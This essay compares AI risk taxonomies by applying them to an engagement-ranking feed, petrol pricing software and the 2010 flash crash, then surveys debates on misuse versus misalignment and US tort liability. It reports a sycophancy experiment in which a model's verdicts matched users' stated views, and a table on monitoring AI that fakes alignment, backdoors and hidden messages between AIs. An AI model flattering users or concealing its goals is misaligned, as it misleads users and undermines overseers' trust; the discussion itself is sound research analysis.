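Sycophancy is another of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment. In an experiment they describe, a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. They suggest two intrinsic reasons. During training, raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own views, and some part of the model may infer how the user feels, which then influences the verdict.

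An engagement feed fits the same description. Its formula rewards comments, which divisive posts reliably draw, and its prediction that a user will comment influences what that user sees. The feed fits even though staff choose its weights by hand, because Shah and colleagues include a faulty reward function among the possible intrinsic reasons.

Chatbot developers endorsed their objective, as platform designers did, since they chose to train on people's approval. They objected to flattery, a side effect of pursuing that approval. A like-for-like comparison therefore depends on whether platform designers endorsed winning replies by making people angry.

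X apparently did not intend this result. Bier called it rage bait and said the company had changed its formula to reduce it. By Shah and colleagues' test, the earlier ranker was misaligned with its developer, for much the same reason as the sycophantic chatbot.

The two cases therefore differ mainly in whether the company endorses the reason for a particular output. A social media company has more cause to do so, because an angry user who keeps replying adds to the engagement it is trying to increase, whereas flattery makes a chatbot's answer worse. The companies' behaviour fits this. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update after three days, while Facebook kept a high weight on comments after its staff had documented what that weighting rewarded.

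The difference may not last. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, so designers at a company that earned money from usage might come to accept its flattery. The model would then stop being misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, although users would get the same answers.

Shah and colleagues claim an advantage for their definition: examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on a given input, whereas the other three areas require looking at how people deploy it. But while examining a model might reveal why it gave an answer, it can't reveal whether the designers would endorse that reason, which is the question in dispute when a company has learned of a harm and kept its formula.

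### Two accounts of structural risk

Structural risk is the obvious category for harm that a developer accepts, and Shah and colleagues define it in two ways. In the extended abstract, a harm is structural if it arises from interactions among several parties and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. In the fuller account in section 4.4, a harm is structural if no human or AI intends it and its cause extends over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract it. The condition about time separates structural risks from mistakes.

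The feed fails the one-change test, because a better-aligned ranker would have removed the harm that came from the ranking. It passes the test in section 4.4 fairly easily, because nobody at Twitter seems to have wanted readers to dislike their opponents, and any lasting effect would build up over months or years. Structural risks can also come from individual human proclivities, according to section 4.4. A feed that keeps impulsive users scrolling is very similar to one of the examples given there, AI-generated entertainment that distracts people from more genuine pursuits.

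The result for pricing software is similar. In an area with two stations, margins would have stayed down if one owner had refused to use the software, so the harm there fails the one-change test.

The software's speed does not rule out calling the harm structural under section 4.4, because margins took about a year to rise. It is harder to say whether station owners intended the harm. Hostility was a by-product of Twitter's objective, but a station's extra margin is money that drivers lose, so an owner who wants the higher margin wants drivers to pay it. Still, most people would hesitate to say that every business that raises a price intends to harm its customers, and an owner who expected the software to bring in more customers may not have foreseen higher prices. If owners did not intend the harm, it is structural.

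The flash crash is the reverse. If the regulators are right, changing the fund's algorithm would have prevented the crash, so the harm fails the one-change test. If the fund's defenders are right that the market would have crashed anyway, the harm passes. Section 4.4 excludes the crash either way, because the fall lasted only minutes and didn't give anyone plenty of time to counteract it.

Almost any accident has causes that go back years, so if those count, the condition about time no longer separates structural risks from mistakes. This counts against placing the crash in section 4.4 by treating the slow growth of a market that relied on fast programs with no duty to keep buying as its real cause, even though regulators had years to deal with that growth.

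The crash was too fast to count as a structural risk, and it doesn't fit the definition of a mistake very well either. Shah and colleagues require the sequence of outputs to be short enough that circumstances stay roughly constant while the system acts. On 6 May, circumstances changed while the fund's algorithm was running, and according to the regulators, the algorithm was part of the cause.

The paper proposes no detailed approach to mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide, though they expect better alignment techniques to help regulators put solutions into practice. The paper covers only incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, so it would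 probably have excluded the three cases anyway. But they say the four areas apply to AI harms in general, so it is fair to test them on smaller ones.

### A decision tree for creators

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use up to five questions to sort harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The scheme covers society-scale harm, including harm to individuals if it is widespread enough.

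1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference.
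5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell themselves classify the 2010 crash as type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. No single group had created all the algorithms, so the answer to the first question is no.

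This answer treats all the algorithms in the market as one technology. If the questions are about the fund's selling algorithm alone, the first answer becomes yes, because one firm supplied it. The second answer is no, because nobody expected a routine hedge to have a major impact on society, so the crash becomes type 2. The regulators' account partly supports this reading, since it starts with one order, but type 1 better fits what happened after 2:41, when other firms' programs began selling too.

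The order of the questions also produces an odd result in Sarao's case. He probably didn't expect his program to have a major impact on society, so any harm it did on that scale would be type 2, and the tree would never reach the question of whether he meant to harm anyone.

For the feed, the first two questions are easy to answer. Twitter created the ranker, and a company that decides what a large public reads surely expects to affect society. The answer to the third depends on the date, because the feed was type 3 before the company had reason to expect harm.

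One of Critch and Russell's fictional examples of type 3 resembles both the feed and the sycophantic chatbot. A company releases an assistant that drafts emails, explains its suggestions, and learns from how often people send its drafts. Explanations that make users nervous about offending someone get better results, so the assistant gives more of them, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The company never wanted this, and its staff later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email as well as measuring usage.

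Once a company expects such harm and carries on for profit, the answer to the third question becomes yes, the answer to the fourth stays no, and the feed becomes type 4. In Critch and Russell's story for this type, some employees complain that nobody has checked whether their company's product benefits its users, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Facebook similarly kept putting engagement first after its staff had documented the effects of the 2018 ranking, so its feed moved towards type 4 mostly because of what people at the company had learned.

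It is hard to say exactly when a feed changes type. In the tree, the change depends on what "the creators" expect, but a large company can contain researchers who predict harm and executives who doubt them. Facebook also repaired part of the problem, which a completely indifferent company would not do. The evidence that ranking has polarized a whole country is weak, so a company might honestly deny that it expected a substantial risk to society. It could also keep its feed in type 3 by avoiding research that might change its expectations.

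Classifying the petrol software depends on whether neighbouring stations bought from the same company, which the economists could not observe. If they bought from different companies, no single group created the technology that raised prices, and the harm is type 1. If one company supplied both, the answer to the tree's first question is yes. The harm is type 2 if that company was small and didn't expect to affect society much. It is type 4 if the company knew its product could raise prices across a country, unless raising margins counts as intending to harm drivers. The tree would then classify the software as criminal weaponization, which can't be what Critch and Russell had in mind for petrol stations.

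Critch and Russell's tree is exhaustive, as they claim, because each question has a yes branch and a no branch. They admit that exhaustiveness alone is not much of an achievement. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive. Unlike Shah and colleagues' areas, the tree gives every harm exactly one type, but only after someone has decided which technology and which creators the questions are about.

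### Widespread deployment

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crimes, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and, in future, systems that escape human control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy.

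The requirement that an AI be general-purpose, meaning that it can perform many kinds of task as chatbots do, excludes all three cases. Twitter's ranker only ordered posts, the stations' software only set prices, and the fund's algorithm only sold futures. The 2026 edition also narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Newer versions of the three cases could qualify, such as a chatbot trained on approval, a language model that sets prices, or many banks relying on the same model to trade.

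If we ignore the limit on scope, we can still check the cases against the three categories. Only Sarao's part in the crash is malicious use. None of the cases is clearly a malfunction, because the software did its job and people could still stop it. Twitter could have switched to a chronological feed, and the Chicago exchange did stop trading for five seconds.

Systemic risk suits the feed best. One of the two chapters on systemic risks covers human autonomy, or people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who has had enough but keeps scrolling on impulse has lost some of that ability. The other chapter, on labour markets, has little to do with any of the three cases. The petrol software fits the general definition of systemic risk in one respect, because margins rose only where adoption was complete.

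The flash crash is a poor fit because it arose from a limited number of programs interacting when buyers were scarce, and it could have happened without widespread deployment.

Systemic and structural risks are different, although writers often use the words similarly. A feed run by one company can be a systemic risk because so many people use it, even if that company could fix it alone. A crash can be a structural risk even if it involves few firms. The European Union's AI Act adds a third meaning. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, whatever the mechanism.

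### Entity, intent and timing

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,612 risks from 65 documents and built two taxonomies to sort them. The first concerns causes and has three parts:

- **Entity:** a decision or action by a human or by an AI system caused the risk.
- **Intent:** the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which counts as intentional, or an unexpected one, which counts as unintentional.
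- **Timing:** the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or that a source describes too vaguely.

The definition of intent is useful for the three cases because it depends on what somebody expected. A company that foresees harm from its feed and carries on counts as causing that harm intentionally, even if it would prefer the harm not to happen. The definition therefore covers accepted harm, which can fall outside Shah and colleagues' definitions. Its drawback is that it puts a company that tolerates a side effect in the same category as a fraudster who wants a victim's money.

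All three harms occurred after deployment. The feed's harms were unintentional until the company expected them and intentional afterwards. The entity could be the AI, which chose the posts, or the staff, who chose the weights. At the petrol stations, the entity depends on whether the programs learned by themselves to stop undercutting or employees noticed the pattern and adjusted the settings. Owners presumably expected to earn more, but may not have expected weaker competition to be the reason. In the crash, people chose to sell without regard to price, and programs carried out most of what followed. As far as anyone knows, no one involved expected the result.

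The second taxonomy sorts risks by subject, under 24 headings. The feed fits "exposure to toxic content", which explicitly includes inflammatory political speech. Pricing software and the crash fit "multi-agent risks", which covers both AI systems that learn to collude because collusion brings the highest reward and failures that cascade from one system to another.

The feed could also fall under other headings. Under "competitive dynamics", Slattery and colleagues cite Critch and Russell on developers who pursue profit and let their technology cause mental illness or misinformation. Under "lack of capability or robustness", they cite the same paper on addictive products that result from poor safeguards in the design. Both concerns apply to engagement ranking.

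The repository also shows that the literature rarely describes harms like these clearly. About 64% of the risks under "exposure to toxic content" don't specify any intent. Only 5% of the documents discuss multi-agent risks, and they differ on intent, with 28% of those risks intentional, 46% unintentional and the rest unspecified. Across the repository, the two most common combinations are humans causing harm intentionally after deployment and AI causing it unintentionally after deployment. These are close to misuse and accidents, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought dominated the field in 2019.

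Slattery and colleagues' coders recorded each risk as the document presented it and tried not to interpret it. Classifying a real event takes more judgement, because someone has to decide which part of it to describe. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, applies the taxonomy to the 2010 crash under the heading "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with AI as the entity and the harm marked as intentional. These labels don't suit a fund that was hedging its shares. They might suit Sarao's spoofing, although a human would then be the more natural entity.

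A test version of the AI Incident Database puts the same crash under "lack of capability or robustness", and lists a human as the entity and the harm as still intentional. A test site is weak evidence of what anyone at the database believes, but the two versions show how easily one event can be classified differently. The coders may also have lacked a better heading. The database describes the taxonomy as having 23 subject headings, one fewer than Slattery and colleagues' later version, and the missing one could be multi-agent risks.

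The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* puts more reported incidents under malicious actors than under any other domain, and the vast majority of those under fraud, scams and manipulation. Filing the crash under fraud makes it look like one more case of misuse. *Gradual loss of control*, an entry in another online catalogue, PromptRiskDB, instead uses the crash to illustrate the risk in its title, although the market fell and rebounded in less than half an hour.

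### The classifications side by side

The table gives the classification that the evidence best supports. Where the answer depends on a disputed or unknown fact, it names that fact.

| Framework | Engagement feed | Pricing software | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Neither clear misuse nor a clear accident; one company could lower the risk to its own users | Structural across the country, but not in an area with two stations | Structural, because another large order could start a similar crash |
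| Shah and colleagues: misuse or misalignment | Misalignment if the designers would reject winning replies through anger; otherwise neither | Neither, if the software company welcomes the higher margins | Neither, for the fund and the high-frequency traders |
| Shah and colleagues: structural risk, extended abstract | No | No, in an area with two stations | No if the regulators are right about the fund's order; yes if the market would have crashed anyway |
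| Shah and colleagues: structural risk, section 4.4 | Yes | Yes, unless wanting higher margins counts as intending harm | No, because it was too fast |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, then willful indifference once the maker expects harm | Diffusion of responsibility, if the stations used different suppliers | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Bengio and colleagues | Out of scope; closest to systemic risk | Out of scope; closest to systemic risk | Out of scope; a poor fit for all three categories |
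| Slattery and colleagues: cause | AI or human; unintentional until the maker expects harm; after deployment | AI or human; intentional if the owners expected weaker competition; after deployment | AI and human; unintentional; after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues: subject | Exposure to toxic content | Multi-agent risks | Multi-agent risks |

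## Whether to keep the line between misuse and misalignment

Harm can fall outside both misuse and misalignment when a company keeps running a feed that it knows spreads anger, or when the developer of pricing software welcomes high margins. Several researchers have argued for redrawing the line between the two categories or dropping it. Most of them were concerned with far larger disasters, up to human extinction, but their arguments are also relevant to feeds, petrol stations and trading programs.

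### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

An older version of the line separates misuse from accidents. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that neither word describes how an existential catastrophe (the "x-risk" of the title) is likely to come about. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event, and "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to cause the catastrophe. Krueger expects reckless deployment by people who don't want a disaster but will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves them, and wrote in the comments that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

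That remark fits Facebook's 2018 ranking from the time its staff documented the anger it rewarded.

Several readers denied that "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, who was later first author on Google DeepMind's four-area scheme, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was "structural" that removed blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He granted that "accident" sounds blameless when nobody is deploying a product.

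Krueger called this a good point, but he still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

Each of them is right about a different case. Facebook could use the word "structural" to blame the harm on competition for users' attention. Calling the flash crash an "accident" directs attention to one careless order, although buyers were already scarce and the fast traders had no duty to keep buying.

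Shah and colleagues' 2025 scheme avoids the argument over connotations by replacing accidents with misalignment and mistakes.

### What the designers wanted

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a distinction that doesn't depend on the word "accident". If an AI kills everyone, either the people who switched it on wanted that or they didn't. Byrnes finds that newcomers assume he means the first case, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise, so he needs a way to talk about the second.

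Rob Bensinger drew the line in much the same place. He added that when a would-be dictator loses control of his AI, the result counts as an accident, because his wishes made no difference to the outcome. Krueger asked him whether "intend" covers only what people seek or also what they can predict. The classification of a feed depends on the answer, because designers who seek only replies may still be able to predict the anger.

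Byrnes himself gave an example that doesn't fit the split between accident and misuse. Two countries at war each use an advanced AI to help them win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Each AI did what its generals wanted, so he wouldn't call the result an accident, but he didn't necessarily want to call either side's behaviour misuse. He agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide such risks. But he saw these situations as edge cases and still considered the line between what designers wanted and what they didn't "pretty solid".

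The petrol stations and the flash crash have the same form as Byrnes's war, with much lower stakes. Each program does roughly what its owner wants, and the harm comes from how the programs interact. Someone who mainly fears a rogue AI can reasonably set such situations aside, but they make up two of the three cases here, so a study of deployed optimizers has to include them.

### Misaligned coalitions

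In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed giving up the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to pursue a harmful goal on its own, and that its behaviour will then look much like that of an AI that chose the goal without being told.

The technical defences are similar too. Ngo paired several of them:

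| Task | When the AI is the problem | When a person is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch what the AI does | Watch what users ask it to do |
| Finding hidden changes of behaviour | Detect an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals | Detect a backdoor, a secret trigger that someone has planted |
| Stopping harmful inputs | Block hidden messages from other AIs | Block jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safeguards |

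He also argued that policy depends more on who the actors are than on whether a human or an AI initiated the harm. Publishing a model that could help design bioweapons looks reckless if terrorists are the main danger, but it may help defenders if the main danger is armies, which will have such models anyway.

Ngo therefore prefers to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He says defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

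Shah and colleagues keep the categories apart because they think the defences differ significantly. Against a malicious user, a developer can train the model to refuse, restrict access to vetted customers and protect the model from theft. Vetting customers does little good if the model is the adversary. For that case they propose better oversight during training and treating the model like an untrusted employee. But they recommend monitoring for both problems, and their method for testing defences against a misaligned model extends the one they use for malicious users. Ngo is therefore right that the defences overlap, though they do so only partly.

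A more serious difficulty with putting both risks in a single category is that reducing one can increase the other, and a single category would make that tradeoff harder to see. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an AI that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to an operator with terrible aims than one that ignores instructions. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. They are writing about AI far more capable than people, but they suggest that today's systems may involve a milder version of this tradeoff.

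These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Ngo's examples are mostly ways of watching or containing a system, which can help no matter who is at fault. The positions conflict when developers change the system's objective. In the petrol market, a program that matched its owner's wishes more closely might raise prices further.

Ngo's coalitions fit the three cases poorly. As far as the evidence on its ranking shows, Twitter sought attention and revenue by lawful means. Even if the extra prominence of Elon Musk's tweets was a grab for influence, it involved only one account and would not explain the hostility towards political opponents. Two stations whose programs stop undercutting each other do gain market power, but they are hardly a coalition if their owners never agreed on anything. The traders of 2010 were not a coalition either, since many were trading against each other.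 Sarao and his program come closest, but he wanted money more than power.

This means that Ngo's proposal can't replace the older categories for ordinary commercial software, though it doesn't refute him, because he was talking about far more dangerous systems. One part of his proposal also applies well to such software, since German drivers lost the same amount whether software or staff kept margins high.

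### Asking whose interests count

Another approach keeps the word "misalignment" but requires anyone who uses it to name the people concerned. Andrew Critch and Krueger had already worked on this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems and sorts situations by how many people and systems are involved. One company instructing one program is the simplest arrangement, and most technical safety research had concentrated on it.

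They argue that it rarely stays simple, because once a system works well for one owner, its makers have reason to sell copies, rivals have reason to imitate it, and outsiders want a say in its use. In the petrol market, for example, margins rose only where neighbouring stations had all adopted the software, so a safety test of one program alone could have found nothing wrong.

Critch and Krueger use the 2010 flash crash as an example of what competing owners' systems can do together. They take no firm view on whether people could manage such interactions without new technical tools. As a reason for hope, they note that countries signed a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.

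*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract to explain why a system fails the parties involved. Counting the parties doesn't explain this. A complete contract would state what an employee earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts can't verify some facts. Designers face similar limits when they write an objective, so errors in objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

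Human workers cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays someone for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

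The selling algorithm of 2010 resembles the robot. A human trader told to sell 75,000 contracts would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed, even without an instruction to. The comparison is less helpful for petrol pricing. A manager hired to maximise profit would understand that joining a cartel was forbidden, but custom doesn't clearly oblige anyone to keep undercutting a rival who has stopped undercutting them.

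The most useful lesson for feeds comes from research on pay, where a strong reward for a measurable goal can be worse than none if another important goal is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who explained why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary even though it could reward test scores. A bonus for scores would draw effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Ranking by clicks can likewise leave readers less satisfied than a random choice of posts would, as in the invented example of six posts.

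### What the wider definition gains and costs

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever its objective differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", who include its designer, its users and others it affects. By this definition, a feed that leaves users worse off is misaligned with them whatever its designers think, and its classification no longer changes when the company learns of the harm. The definition leaves out what the company knew, so anyone assigning blame has to consider that separately.

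*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reaches a similar position by treating alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society. An AI is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. An engagement feed can favour the developer over the user, and pricing software can favour its user, the petrol station, over society. The flash crash fits less well, because the fund was itself selling into the falling market, so the software hardly favoured anyone.

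*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses on the developer's side of this relationship. An assistant changes whenever its developer updates the model, revises its persona or adjusts a content policy, so research on the assistant's behaviour alone misses those decisions. The paper's framework is for assistants that people come to rely on over time, but Facebook made the same kind of decision when it put engagement ahead of a wider fix.

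The wider definition covers too much. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, including perfect competition, free trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as a form of alignment and departures from it as failures of alignment. By that standard, a petrol station with local market power is misaligned even if its owner sets every price by hand, and so is a factory that pollutes a river. Almost any externality counts as misalignment, so the term no longer identifies anything about the software.

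Korinek and Balwit offer a way to limit this. They count a company's AI system as aligned with society even if improving it takes customers from a rival, because society permits lawful competition that benefits consumers. This defence doesn't cover pricing software that ends undercutting, since consumers pay the higher prices. Such software can therefore count as misaligned with society even if no owner breaks the law. The limit is less helpful for feeds, because people disagree about how much political anger is acceptable.

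*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) accepts that some misalignment is everywhere, so the practical question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. It traces misalignment to poor objectives, missing information and conflicts between the people affected. The feed has at least a poor objective, since engagement is an imperfect proxy, and a conflict, since the company and its users want different things. The problem with the pricing software is mainly a conflict between the people affected.

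LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect a greater variety of people. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to its narrow task. The petrol software shows that a narrow task isn't enough for alignment. Its objective was easy to write down, but petrol sellers and buyers want different prices.

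### Structure as a cause

Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, in the way climate change is. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the primer he recommends, argues against estimating such a share. It presents structure mainly as a perspective on risk. Any harm can have structural causes, meaning incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do damage, so it makes more sense to ask how much those incentives contributed to a particular harm.

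The primer's examples cross the usual categories of accident, misuse and structural risk. Uber's engineers switched off a brake partly because of competition, so what looks like an accident also had a structural cause. Misuse can have one too, since researchers who publish language models to build their reputations may help someone else spread misinformation. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) likewise treats misuse and system failures as connected to wider social forces, with feedback between them.

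Even Sarao's spoofing had a structural cause, since it relied on programs that other firms had good commercial reasons to build, but that doesn't make him less responsible.

The same reasoning answers Shah's worry about blame. Putting Facebook's feed in a "structural" category suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. If we instead treat structure as one cause among several, falling engagement can help explain why Facebook kept its formula, and Facebook can still be to blame for keeping it.

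In the discussion under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, arguing that the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. The person who replied agreed with much of this and suggested a simpler rule, that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination. This list doesn't quite describe a company that understands the harm it causes and accepts it, because such a company may be neither malicious nor incompetent, and its incentives explain the choice but don't justify it.

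## Liability for a product that worked as designed

Judges and juries decide whether a company broke a legal duty and what it owes as a result. They do not use AI risk taxonomies, so they do not have to decide whether Facebook's ranker was misaligned or whether its effects were structural. But they examine many of the facts that divide the taxonomies, because most legal duties depend on what the company intended, what it knew and what it could have changed.

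### What a claimant must prove

In a hypothetical case, a video app picks whichever clip it predicts will keep the user watching longest, and starts each clip as soon as the last one ends. A 13-year-old girl watches until three in the morning for most of a year and becomes depressed. The software works as designed, and nobody intends to harm her. Her parents sue in the United States, where the details of the law vary by state.

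Her hardest claim to prove would be that the company harmed her intentionally. In US law, a company intends a harm if it wants the harm or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. Statistical knowledge that some people will be harmed generally isn't enough. A carmaker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes, but courts don't conclude that it intends their deaths. A company that foresees illness among some of its heaviest users is in much the same position.

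Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The parents would have to show that the company owed their daughter a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused her injury. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

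B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose the parents argue that the app should have paused every half hour at night. The pause would cost $5 million a year in lost advertising and annoyed users. It would spare 200 children a year an illness that costs each of them $50,000, or $10 million in total, so the company was negligent to leave it out. But if a reasonable company would have expected only 40 illnesses, the expected loss was $2 million, less than the cost of the pause, and the company was not negligent, even though 200 children fell ill.

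A company can also be negligent by failing to warn people of a danger it should have known about.

A design defect claim concerns the product more than the care its makers took. Many states apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if the harm a reasonable alternative would have avoided outweighs that alternative's drawbacks. The parents' alternative would be the app with a nightly pause. California's version favours claimants, who since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) have only had to show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors may also use hindsight, so they could count all 200 illnesses even if nobody could have expected more than 40.

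These tests were written for physical goods, and courts disagree about whether an app is a product. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over a teenager's suicide, raised new questions about how to apply the alternative-design test to a chatbot.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If the rule applied to the video app, the company would owe $10 million a year whether it had expected 200 illnesses or 40, so it would have a good reason to find out the true number.

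| Standard | What the parents must prove, besides injury and causation | Does the company's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The company wanted the harm or knew it was substantially certain | Yes, and it must be actual knowledge |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have taken the precaution or given a warning | Yes, including what it should have known |
| Design defect | A safer and workable design existed, or, in California, only that the design caused the injury | It depends on the state |
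| Strict liability | The activity is one to which the rule applies | No |

In Critch and Russell's decision tree, a company could keep its feed in the "worse than expected" category by avoiding research into its effects. Negligence law makes that strategy riskier, because a jury can decide that the company should have done the research. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on whether the designers would have endorsed the ranker's reasons, but a court does not need to know that.

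### When nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. People are responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing roughly what a machine will do and being able to influence it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will learn once it is in use. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they do.

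The size of this gap depends on how precise a prediction has to be. Facebook could not have said which posts its 2018 formula would promote, but within a year its staff had documented the kind of post it rewarded. The gap is more plausible in the petrol market, where a software company may not have foreseen that its programs would stop undercutting each other. Even there, the company's excuse would weaken once margins had risen and somebody at the company could have noticed.

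Blame is hard to assign when many people each contribute a little to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. At Facebook, it would be hard to pick out one person who deserves most of the blame, because some staff ran the surveys, others chose the weights, managers approved the launch, and users supplied the angry comments.

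When many employees contribute to a harm, the law lets claimants sue the company, which is liable for what its employees do at work. That is enough for a feed with one owner, but it helps much less in a flash crash, where the people who contributed work for many firms.

### Two proposals

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) discusses laws that depend on a state of mind. If a firm's employee lies about a rival, a court can ask what the employee knew, but a program that produces the same falsehood may have no mental state to find. The firm could then escape liability by replacing the employee with software.

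Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people and companies behind the program by objective standards. Courts could presume that a company intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could require a certain level of care regardless of intent. The proposal borrows from the law on employers and other principals, who are often responsible for what people do on their behalf. Ayres and Balkin argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

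For the video app, the second option is little more than ordinary negligence. The first option would change the result, because a company that could foresee some illness would count as intending it. That seems too harsh on a company that tolerates a side effect without wanting it. A standard of reasonable care avoids that harshness but gives a company little guidance when the technology is new and the industry hasn't agreed on what careful firms do.

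Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the wrong standard for advanced AI because a claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution, still impose a serious risk on everyone else, and avoid liability. Under strict liability, the developer would have to count that risk as a cost when deciding whether to release the system.

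Weil would add punitive damages because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Suppose that every accident costing $10 million carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million per accident, so a court would add about $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million. Developers would then pay in advance for risks that no court could make them pay for afterwards. Weil would also require them to carry insurance.

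One objection is that developers capture only part of the good their products do, so if they must pay for all of the harm, they may hold back systems that would have benefited the public overall. A more basic difficulty is that feeds seem not to meet the legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of US tort law, limits that category to activities that are not in common use and that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Scrolling through a feed is very common, and most of the harm is psychological.

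A legislature could impose strict liability anyway, but the claimant would still have to prove that the feed caused the illness. In the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, the main dispute was over causation.

### The Los Angeles case

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley (K.G.M. in court papers), said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health worse. She sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

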